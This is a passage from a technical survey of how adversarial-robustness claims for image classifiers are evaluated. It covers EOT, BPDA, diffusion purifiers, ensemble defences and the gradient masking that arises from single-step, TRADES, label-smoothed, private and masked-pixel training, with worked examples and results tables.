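Suppose the average gradient for some pixel is 0.1, and the gradients from single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign, and one draw gives the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1)$, or 54%. Averaging $k$ draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$:

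| Draws per step | Standard deviation of the mean | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 98% |

A pixel with half the signal needs four times as many draws for the same reliability.

More iterations can partly replace more draws per step, because each iteration uses new random values. With one draw per step and no projection, 100 steps move this pixel an average of eight steps in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about ten. A long PGD run can therefore make some progress against a random defence without EOT, while a short one makes very little.

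### Deciding when an image counts as broken

A randomised classifier may label the same perturbed image correctly in seven runs and wrongly in three, so its measured robust accuracy depends on the evaluator's rule for counting an image as robust. The table shows how often an image would count as robust under four such rules if each run has an independent 30% or 70% chance of being wrong.

| The image counts as robust if | Wrong in 30% of runs | Wrong in 70% of runs |
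|---|---|---|
| one run is right | 70% | 30% |
| all of 10 runs are right | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
| at least one of 10 runs is right | over 99.99% | 97% |
| more than half of 11 runs are right | 92% | 8% |

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single run understates the risk from attackers who can submit an image repeatedly. The second rule, often called worst-of-10, covers that case. The third is the hardest for the attacker, so it suits an evaluator who wants to show beyond doubt that a defence has failed. The fourth applies when the defender runs the model several times and takes a vote.

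Randomness can provide real protection. Suppose a defence makes one of three equally likely random draws on each run, and the attacker can fool any one of them, but no single perturbation fools two. An attacker who knew the draw would always succeed. Without that knowledge, the best perturbation works in a third of runs, and a more accurate gradient cannot raise that rate. A majority vote over many runs would almost always be right. But an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1 - (2/3)^{10}$, or 98%.

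Now suppose that one perturbation fools all three draws. True robust accuracy is then zero under every rule, and any robustness the evaluator measures is due to noisy gradients or some other fault in the attack. EOT helps separate the two cases because it searches for a perturbation that works across draws. If accuracy keeps falling as $k$ grows, gradient noise caused at least part of the measured robustness.

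### Pruned activations and resized images

Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning, in which each layer randomly sets some of its outputs to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. They evaluated it by taking a single step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues instead summed the gradients from ten draws at each iteration, which gives the same direction as averaging them. They also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradient explode.

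Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at $\varepsilon = 0.015$ and to 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. Even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all 10 runs, accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ was below 10%. For most images, a single perturbation therefore worked under nearly every random draw of the network, and the randomness had protected the network mainly by making the gradient unreliable for the attacker.

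Xie and colleagues defended a classifier by randomising its input. The defence enlarges a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330, then pads it with zeros to 331×331 at a random position, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack computed its perturbation on a small, fixed set of these combinations, and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on ImageNet images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible".

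But an attacker doesn't need to try every pattern. According to Athalye and colleagues, the original attack overfitted to its fixed set of patterns, so its perturbations didn't work on others. EOT draws new patterns at each iteration, so the perturbation has to work on patterns in general. With $\varepsilon = 0.031$, EOT lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and produced the attacker's chosen label for every image, even under the 10-of-10 rule.

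### Gradients through an inner loop

Some defences run a loop on the image before classifying it, for example to move it towards images that are likely under a generative model. The output of each pass is the input to the next, so backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the passes. Over 100 passes, the product is about 0.00003 if each derivative is 0.9, and about 13,800 if each is 1.1.

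A vanishing gradient can be accurate and still useless. For example, a loop might take a number between 0 and 1 and, on each pass, halve its distance to the nearer end. Each pass has a derivative of one half, so after 20 passes the derivative is $2^{-20}$, or about one millionth. By then the loop behaves almost exactly like rounding, taking an input of 0.45 to practically 0 and an input of 0.55 to practically 1.

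An exploding gradient describes the model only over a tiny range. With a derivative of 13,800, the straight-line approximation predicts that changing the input by 0.0001 would change the output by 1.4. That is more than the full range of a pixel value, so the approximation must fail for changes well below 0.0001. A PGD step of ordinary size therefore moves the input outside the range where the gradient is informative.

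Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by changing variables, which they call reparameterization. Let $g$ be the loop and $f$ the classifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

If the attacker sets $x = h(z)$, the defended model computes $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$. The attacker can then search over $z$ and backpropagate through $f$ and $h$ alone.

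For example, suppose a defence uses many small steps to move any point in the plane to the nearest point on the unit circle. The function $h(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$ always gives a point on the circle, which the defence does not change, so the attacker only needs to search for the best angle $z$. This limits the attack to inputs that the defence would not change, and the attacker must still find one within the perturbation budget.

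### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend uses a generative model that assigns a probability to every image. It searches within $\varepsilon$ of the input for the most probable image and gives that image to the classifier. Song and colleagues claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. They dismissed attacks on the complete system, arguing that the gradient would vanish and that the attacks would require too much computation.

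PixelDefend's output is always close to its input, so Athalye and colleagues could attack it without changing variables. They used BPDA, which substitutes a derivative on the backward pass. The attack reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%, which is consistent with what Uesato and colleagues found. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

Defense-GAN replaces an image of a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator network $G$ can produce, which it finds by gradient descent on the generator's input $z$. The generator is a natural choice for $h$, and Athalye and colleagues used it to find images $G(z)$ that were close to real digits but fooled the classifier. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, so the defence would then have 0% accuracy.

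However, the search in the real defence is imperfect. It doesn't reliably return the image it started from, and this was enough to defeat the first attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, which left 55% accuracy. That protection depends on the defence's search errors, so an attack that models those errors better might remove more of it.

### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. A purifier uses one to clean an image before classification. It first mixes the input with random noise:

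$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A smaller $\alpha$ leaves less of the original image. The model then removes the noise over many steps, usually adding a little new noise at each one. The designers hope the noise drowns out the adversarial perturbation while the model restores the image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) applied this idea in DiffPure, which later evaluations use as a standard test case.

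*DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles for an attacker: vanishing or exploding gradients, randomness and memory. Memory is a problem because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every denoising step, and each step runs a large network. Evaluators have dealt with this in four ways:

- BPDA skips the purifier on the backward pass.
- The adjoint method solves a second differential equation to recover the gradient. It is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
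- A surrogate process replaces the purifier with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and backpropagates through that.
- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the other intermediate results when backpropagation needs them. It gives the exact gradient if the recomputation matches the original run.

The original evaluation of DiffPure used the adjoint method. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared this method with BPDA and the surrogate on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, running PGD for 200 iterations with 20 draws per gradient. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA and 74.38% under the adjoint method, but 46.84% with the surrogate. The robust accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, was 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% with the surrogate.

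BPDA had worked well against PixelDefend, whose output stays within $\varepsilon$ of the input. A diffusion purifier changes much more of the image, which may be why the identity approximates it poorly. In *Keep It Real* (2025), three purified versions of one input show large visible differences.

Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion but whose creators had also relied on the adjoint method. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 53.69% without SODEF and 57.76% with it when the attack used adjoint gradients. When the attack used direct backpropagation, accuracy with SODEF was only 49.28%, which showed that the defence had made the classifier easier to attack and that the apparent improvement came from the faulty adjoint gradients.

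The choice of attack also affected measured accuracy. DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 17 points more than under PGD with EOT. Liu and colleagues (2024) also chose PGD in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, partly because AutoAttack's version for randomised defences is sometimes weaker against purifiers than its standard version.

The original DiffPure evaluation tested whether it averaged enough draws. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, accuracy stopped falling at five draws per gradient. But averaging removes only random error. If the adjoint gradient is systematically wrong, the average of many draws settles on the wrong direction, and accuracy levels off too early. *ADBM* (2024) found that some later evaluations had used too few iterations or draws, and it measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 42% to 49%, depending on how much noise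 the purifier added.

### What DiffBreak corrected

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the existing implementations of attacks that use checkpointing. Standard attack software purified copies of an image one at a time, so evaluators could average only a few draws per gradient. The *DiffBreak* code purifies the copies in parallel and can average up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10. A popular library for solving the equations also rounded the times of the denoising steps. Checkpointing code that didn't copy this rounding called the network at slightly different times when it recomputed a step, so it computed the gradient of a slightly different purifier.

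Recomputation should also reuse the noise from the original run. This makes little difference for DiffPure, where the added noise cancels out of the derivative, but it matters for some guided purifiers. GDMP, a guided purifier, compares the partly cleaned image with the original input and uses the comparison to steer the next step. The input therefore affects the result through extra paths, which basic checkpointing leaves out. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which the software disables by default. Kassis and colleagues also report that the code for DiffHammer contained a faulty version of the surrogate method.

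The missing guidance paths had the largest effect on MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has no meaningful gradient. The published robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the complete gradient, it was 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 runs and 2.73% if a single wrong run counted as a failure. The majority figure is the fairer comparison, since a model that is wrong in only 5% of runs would almost never be right in all 128.

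For the two older purifiers, Kassis and colleagues measured robust accuracy under the worst-of-10 rule and under a majority vote of ten runs. The table gives their results as percentages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The third row comes from the earlier evaluation by Wang, Fu and colleagues, which did not include a vote.

| Attack | DiffPure, worst of 10 | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of 10 | GDMP, majority |
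|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.06 | 91.02 | 91.80 | 92.19 |
| BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| Full gradient, earlier code | 36.91 | – | 31.05 | – |
| Full gradient, corrected code | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| DiffHammer, corrected code | 10.16 | 38.28 | 7.81 | 25.39 |

Under the same worst-of-10 rule, the corrected code lowered DiffPure's accuracy by about 20 points. Some of the drop may come from switching the attack from PGD to AutoAttack. But the earlier "full" gradient had produced a weaker attack than BPDA, which skips the purifier when computing gradients, and that alone suggests an error in the code. The test set had 256 images, giving a standard error of two to three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

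The counting rule accounts for much of the remaining difference between published figures. When Kassis and colleagues tested a single run, as most earlier papers had, they measured 48.05% for DiffPure after ten iterations, compared with the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues measured. Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% using their surrogate, though with different settings and many more iterations. So evaluators had probably removed most of the overestimate for DiffPure under the single-run rule by 2023.

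The 39.45% accuracy under a majority vote is the best candidate for real protection, because an undefended classifier has close to 0% accuracy at this budget and the attack used the purifier's full gradient. Kassis and colleagues also found that voting over more runs made DiffPure more robust, as in the three-draw example, where different runs need different perturbations. But the attack averaged only ten draws per gradient, so noise may account for some of the 39%.

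### Whether averaging is the right goal

Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that EOT can misdirect an attack on a purifier. If half of the draws have a gradient of 1 at some pixel and the other half have a gradient of −1, the average is zero, even though changing the pixel in either direction would make errors more likely in half of the runs. Their attack, DiffHammer, therefore concentrates on the most vulnerable draws.

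Kassis and colleagues disagree, arguing that an accurate gradient lets an ordinary attack steer the purifier's random path, so there is no fixed group of vulnerable draws to single out. They point out that DiffHammer gained only about one percentage point, or three images, on DiffPure under the majority vote, and did clearly worse on GDMP.

Under the worst-of-10 rule, however, DiffHammer left DiffPure with seven points less accuracy than the ordinary attack did, a difference of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to chance, but a simpler explanation is that specialising in the vulnerable draws helps an attacker who needs only one error in ten runs, but not one who has to win a vote. EOT maximises the average loss, which isn't exactly the right objective under either rule.

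Kassis and colleagues also present a theorem that an attack on the whole system pushes the purifier towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. This undermines the argument that a purifier is safe because it always returns natural images. But the theorem gives no bound on how often an attack succeeds within a given budget, so the case against DiffPure rests on the measurements.

### Attacks outside the pixel budget

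Kassis and colleagues defeated the majority vote with another attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. Instead of limiting each pixel's change, it limits perceptual distance, a trained network's measure of how different two images look. No purifier kept more than 3.13% accuracy under this attack. Since the changes can exceed 8/255, this result doesn't contradict the 39.45%, but it shows that DiffPure's remaining protection doesn't carry over to a different threat model.

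A newer purifier, *TARO* (2026), reportedly stays much more robust under this attack than two standard purifiers, which drop to 0.0%. The evaluation averaged 20 draws per gradient, whereas Kassis and colleagues averaged 128 on CIFAR-10, so its attack may have been weaker. A second test used examples computed on a DiffPure model, but such transfer attacks are usually weak.

All these evaluations are harder because they require so much computation. *Keep It Real* attacked a purifier that runs for only nine steps, few enough to backpropagate through directly, and measured a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 attack iterations. The attack took two days on two A100 data-centre chips. Athalye and colleagues don't count this extra computing time as robustness. They consider a defence that takes ten seconds to attack just as broken as one that takes one second.

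### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines randomness with an unusual way of merging predictions. The defence makes four copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and small random changes in position and colour to each, and feeds them to the network as one stack. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each predict a label, because an attack that fools the last layer often fails to fool the earlier ones.

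A rule called CrossMax merges the predictions in three steps:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Output the third-highest remaining score for each class.

This stops one fooled layer from deciding the label. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks, without adversarial training, and reported robust accuracies of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, using AutoAttack's version for random models. The best published result on CIFAR-100 at the time was 42.67%. As further evidence, they showed that perturbations computed on the defence often resembled the target class, which is also typical of robust models.

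CrossMax makes gradient attacks difficult. Apart from the subtracted maxima, each class's output depends only on the layer whose score for that class currently ranks third. When the attack raises that score far enough, another layer takes third place and the gradient changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented this switching as a strength of the design.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the single-network version with the released code and strengthened the attack in stages. They computed the perturbation on a copy of the model that averaged the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax, then transferred it to the real defence. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

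| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and one based on AutoPGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Removing CrossMax from the attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 points, and adding EOT lowered it by another five. The five-point drop understates the effect of the randomness, because 500 PGD steps already average over many draws, and the "further tuning" included up to 100 draws per gradient as well as a margin loss. In a separate test, increasing the number of draws to about 100 strengthened the AutoPGD attack, but using more than that gave no consistent gain.

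Plots of the loss around an image also show both problems. With the random choices switched on, the loss surface was full of spikes. When Zhang and colleagues fixed those choices, the surface became much smoother but still had a pronounced local minimum where an attack could get stuck. Averaging the gradient over random draws therefore could not have repaired it completely.

The model classified about 11% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly under every attack, so the true robust accuracy of this version is at most about 11%. Ordinary adversarial training gives about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at nearly the same perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues could not attack the three-network combination behind the original 72% claim because it was not public.

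The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation reported accuracy close to zero because of a mistake in the attack. It ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the total perturbation could therefore reach 160/255. Accuracy measured with an attack that exceeds its budget can fall below the true robust accuracy, so it is no longer an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

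Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a correctly bounded attack. His model used predictions from all 54 layers and was stronger than the one in the first evaluation, so this figure and the 13.6% can both be correct. He also argues that some successful perturbations change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of labels, most people chose the same wrong label as the model. Two images are little evidence, but if the effect is common, an 8/255 budget allows some changes that a good classifier should respond to.

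## Training that makes the gradient misleading

Training alone can mask a network's gradient, even if the network has no rounding, randomness or long loops. Every operation may be differentiable and the computed gradient exact, yet the gradient can still lead an attack away from inputs the network misclassifies. Most known cases come from training against a weak attack, because training can lower the loss by making that attack fail.

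### Two ways to pass a single-step test

Adversarial training aims to minimise the worst loss within the budget, averaged over the training images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Searching for the worst perturbation takes several gradient computations per image. Single-step training saves time by using the loss at $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$, the image after one FGSM step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* points out that a flexible enough network can bring that loss close to zero in two ways. It can be robust, so that no allowed perturbation has a high loss:

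$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

Or high-loss perturbations still exist and the single step misses them:

$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training can make the network's gradient misleading, a result the paper calls a degenerate minimum. This can happen because the attack uses that same gradient, so each weight update also changes the next attack.

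Take one image and follow it in the direction that FGSM chooses. Let $t$ be the share of the budget used, and suppose the margin is 0.2 at the image, −0.1 at half the budget and 0.3 at the full budget. A curve through these points is

$$m(t) = 0.2 - 1.3t + 1.4t^2$$

The slope at the image is −1.3, so the straight-line approximation predicts a margin of −1.1 at the full budget. FGSM uses the whole budget in one step and reaches a margin of 0.3, so the image is counted as safe, with a larger margin than the clean image had. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches a margin of −0.04 after one step and −0.1 after two, so the first step is enough to cause an error.

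The gradient at the image was exact and pointed towards real errors, which lay between about 20% and 73% of the budget. FGSM failed because the slope changed sign within its single step. PGD can fail for the same reason if the range containing the errors is narrower than its steps.

### Error rates on ImageNet

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* looked for the degenerate minimum in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples with budgets up to 16/256. Their training attack, Step-LL, takes one gradient step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The paper also trained an Inception ResNet v2 network in the same way.

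It then compared several attacks at a budget of 16/256. A new attack, R+Step-LL, first moves each pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then uses the other half for a gradient step. The two-step attack uses the gradient for both half-steps. The table gives error rates in per cent, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary training | Inception v3, single-step training | Inception ResNet v2, single-step training |
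|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.8 |
| Step-LL, white-box | 69.6 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Step-LL, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 31.0 |
| R+Step-LL, white-box | 80.0 | 64.8 | 37.5 |
| Two-step attack, white-box | 86.3 | 58.3 | 41.6 |

On both networks with single-step adversarial training, a perturbation computed on a different network caused more errors than one computed with full access to the network under attack. On Inception v3, the white-box single-step attack raised the error rate by less than five percentage points, while R+Step-LL raised it by almost 43.

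R+Step-LL and the two-step attack both end with a gradient step that uses half the perturbation budget. They differ only in the first step, which uses random signs in R+Step-LL and the gradient at the clean image in the two-step attack. The random step did better by 6.5 points on Inception v3 but did not do better on Inception ResNet v2, so the same training can mask the gradient to different degrees in different networks.

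On the Inception v3 network with single-step training, a single-step attack achieved only about 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 19% on the ordinary network. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the images. The masking didn't come from a flat loss, since the average gradient norm was higher with single-step training (0.17) than on the ordinary network (0.10).

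Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weak against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on ordinary Inception v3. The trained network seems to have learned to generate weak perturbations. If it had only learned to recognise the perturbations used in training, they should still have fooled Inception v4 about as often.

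The paper's remedy is to take some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network can't influence. In one version, the highest error rate under a set of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but the white-box Step-LL error rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. An evaluator who ran only Step-LL would have concluded that the new network was less robust. The error rose partly because the network was trained on fewer white-box examples. But masking had also decreased, since the single step now achieved 18% of the iterative attack's loss. Stronger white-box attacks remained about as effective as before.

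### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training often works at first and then fails partway through, when the network loses its robustness to PGD while its accuracy under the training attack stays high. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) followed this process in a network they trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. After 4,000 training iterations, FGSM and PGD at 8/255 produced similar average losses, but after 60,000 the loss under PGD was much higher. The problem began at around 8,000 iterations, when the network's logits for the single-step and multi-step versions of an image started to diverge. In a network they trained with PGD, the two sets of logits stayed close throughout.

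When Vivek and Babu attacked the networks with FGSM at increasing budgets, the average loss rose steadily for the PGD-trained network but not for the FGSM-trained one. The example above shows why, since its margin is negative at half the budget and positive again at the full budget. The same effect may also explain why the FGSM-trained network that Gomes tested was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images.

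A developer can detect the collapse during training by running a short PGD attack on held-out images, and can then go back to an earlier version of the network. Accuracy under the training attack doesn't show the collapse.

Vivek and Babu propose three regularisers, or penalties added to the training loss. The first penalises the distance between the logits for the FGSM and multi-step versions of an image. In the example, FGSM ends at a margin of 0.3 and PGD at about −0.1, so the penalty would be large. Vivek and Babu report robustness similar to that of multi-step training, though computing the multi-step versions takes up some of the time that single-step training saves.

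Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign, from 2020, compares gradients instead of logits. Its penalty is

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty is zero if the loss is linear over the whole region. In the one-direction example, the slope reverses at 46% of the budget, so a random point between the two ends of the range has the opposite slope about 27% of the time.

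Adding a random step to the training attack may not be enough. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* trained an MNIST network on the FGSM version of its randomised attack, and the network's accuracy was over 90% against that attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. A regulariser could fail similarly if the network learned to make the two attacks in the penalty agree while a third still caused errors. Evaluators should therefore include attacks not used in training.

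### Multi-step training and TRADES

Training with PGD makes this kind of masking harder, but may not rule it out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained an MNIST network on PGD examples with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and then attacked it under an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.0. The network's accuracy was 92.8% under $\ell_2$ PGD but 0.0% under their own attack, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the current image before each step.

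They explain this as another degenerate minimum, in which training has made the loss so flat around each image that PGD has little gradient to follow. On ImageNet, by contrast, the gradient grew larger and the loss surface more curved. The effect also appeared only when the attacker switched norms. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget used in training, PGD left accuracy at 92.5% and the new attack left it at 91.3%.

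MNIST may be a special case. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* notes that rounding them to those two values gives similar robustness without adversarial training. A network that learned something like this rounding would ignore small changes to every pixel and have almost no gradient. An $\ell_2$ attacker could still defeat it by changing a few pixels a lot. This would fit with Li and colleagues not finding the same effect on CIFAR-10, although their own explanation is that even a degenerate minimum is difficult to reach on more complex images.

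TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, minimises

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

where $D$ measures how much the network's predictions for the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$ differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that difference. During training, PGD looks for the $x'$ that makes $D$ as large as possible. When $x' = x$, the difference is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. The search therefore has to start from a randomly perturbed image.

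A 2025 paper by a different Li and co-authors found gradient masking in TRADES at certain settings of the batch size, the learning rate and $\beta$, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness evaluation with accompanying test software. The results of a careful evaluation of one TRADES network therefore may not hold for another trained with different settings.

Their diagnosis used the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC). For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, its value at an attacked image $x + \delta$ with loss gradient $g$ is

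$$\sum_i \big(\varepsilon |g_i| - \delta_i g_i\big)$$

This is the additional loss that the linear approximation predicts the attack could gain within the budget. A pixel adds nothing if it is already at the edge of its range in the direction of the gradient, and $2\varepsilon|g_i|$ if it is at the opposite edge. A high value after an attack means that the attack stopped at a point where the approximation still predicts a large gain.

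In the one-direction example, FOSC is 3.0 where FGSM ends and 0.15 where PGD ends after two steps, with the negative margin as the loss and the budget as the unit of distance. At FGSM's endpoint, the gradient points back towards the errors that FGSM skipped. But FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it can't detect a saturated or flat loss.

The proposed remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the training images. This seems reasonable because the network then trains on points around each image, where a narrow dip in the margin would raise the loss.

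### Logit pairing and strong label smoothing

Logit pairing adds a penalty on the distance between a network's logits for two images. In adversarial logit pairing, these are a clean image and its attacked version:

$$\lambda\, \|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2$$

The first regulariser of Vivek and Babu belongs to the same family, except that it pairs two attacked versions. The penalty is small if the network is robust, but training can also make it small by causing the attack to produce a weak $x'$, as in single-step training, or by shrinking the logits. Dividing all the logits by 10 divides the penalty by 100 without changing any decisions, although the ordinary training loss discourages this.

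Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018 and reported that it raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the network with many more PGD steps and lowered its accuracy to 0.6%.

Label smoothing shrinks the logits more directly. Instead of training the network to give the true label a probability of 1, it sets a target of $1-s$ and divides $s$ equally among the other classes. With ten classes, a network that meets this target has a gap between the true label's logit and each of the others of

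$$\log\frac{9(1-s)}{s}$$

The gap is 4.4 for mild smoothing with $s = 0.1$, but only 0.81 for strong smoothing with $s = 0.8$. Such small gaps can't saturate the softmax. The attack is harder because all nine wrong classes now have the same probability, so the cross-entropy gradient weights them equally.

Suppose the attacker can change one pixel by $x$, between −1 and 1, and the true label's logit starts 0.81 above the logit of each of the nine wrong classes. As $x$ increases, the true label's logit stays constant, the logit of one wrong class, A, rises at a rate of 1, and the other eight fall at a rate of 0.2 each. The nine slopes add up to $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$, so cross-entropy PGD decreases $x$. At $x = -1$, the closest wrong classes are still 0.61 behind the true label. PGD therefore misses the error at $x = 1$, where class A is ahead of the true label by 0.19.

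An attack targeted at class A finds the error at once. Random starts also help because class A gets more weight once $x$ is positive. About 30% of random starts lead to the error, and multiplying the logits by 5.4, which restores the gap of 4.4, raises that to about 46%. Testing networks trained with strong label smoothing therefore requires targeted attacks on many classes and at several logit scales. The example doesn't show how often real networks behave this way.

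### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can influence a model, so that the model reveals little about individual people in its data. The usual training method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for each example, shortens it to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise to the total:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{clip}(g_i, C) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big)$$

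Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ the batch size and $\sigma$ the noise level. This procedure is not designed to stop attacks, but *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* found that choosing these settings poorly can mask the gradient, even though the private models it tested were generally less robust than ordinary ones.

The noise may cause this by making the weights too large. If nothing counteracts it, the noise moves each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\eta\sigma C\sqrt{T}/B$ after $T$ steps. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$, $B = 100$ and 10,000 steps, the standard deviation is 0.1 for $C = 1$ and 1.0 for $C = 10$. Weights in a layer with 400 inputs typically start at around 0.07, so the larger value would be many times their initial size. Large weights can produce large logits, which saturate the softmax.

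The finished network contains no randomness, so averaging gradients over repeated runs would not change them. If saturation is causing the masking, dividing the logits by a constant should make the attack effective again. Without this correction, a developer who compares privacy settings by accuracy under PGD could choose the most masked network, believing it to be the most robust.

### Training on images with masked pixels

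Some training methods mask parts of the input image, which is different from both the attacker's perturbation mask and the model's gradient masking. Randomly removing input pixels during training reduced gradient masking in some of the MNIST experiments in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, presumably because it made the training perturbations more varied.

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, use the gradient to choose which pixels to remove. Their method, ConjMask, starts from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and continues training it. It masks only images that the network gets wrong, or gets right with less than 20% confidence. For each of these, it does the following:

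1. Compute the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image.
2. In each colour channel, scale the pixel values and the gradient to unit length and multiply them entry by entry.
3. Select the pixels with the largest absolute products, up to a quarter of each channel for a ResNet-18 network.
4. Blur the selection into a soft mask $M$ and blend in random values $R$.

The network then trains on

$$x_{\text{mask}} = x \odot (1 - M) + R \odot M$$

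with the true label. At test time it receives ordinary images. The rule for selecting pixels has an odd consequence. After the usual normalisation, a pixel of average brightness has a value near zero, so its product is near zero however steep its gradient is. An attacker can still change that pixel.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ConjMask with LogitReg added. LogitReg penalises the variance of the logits and pulls the prediction for the masked image towards the prediction for an image whose pixels all have the same value. The table shows percentage accuracy at 8/255.

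| Network and training | Clean | PGD | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57 | 44.14 | 43.92 | 42.27 |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask | 85.27 | 77.55 | 77.02 | 1.28 |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask and LogitReg | 87.64 | 62.71 | 36.92 | 43.29 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask | 83.91 | 69.10 | 68.28 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask and LogitReg | 81.18 | 48.48 | 21.89 | 28.36 |
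| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask | 71.49 | 39.19 | 29.49 | 13.96 |
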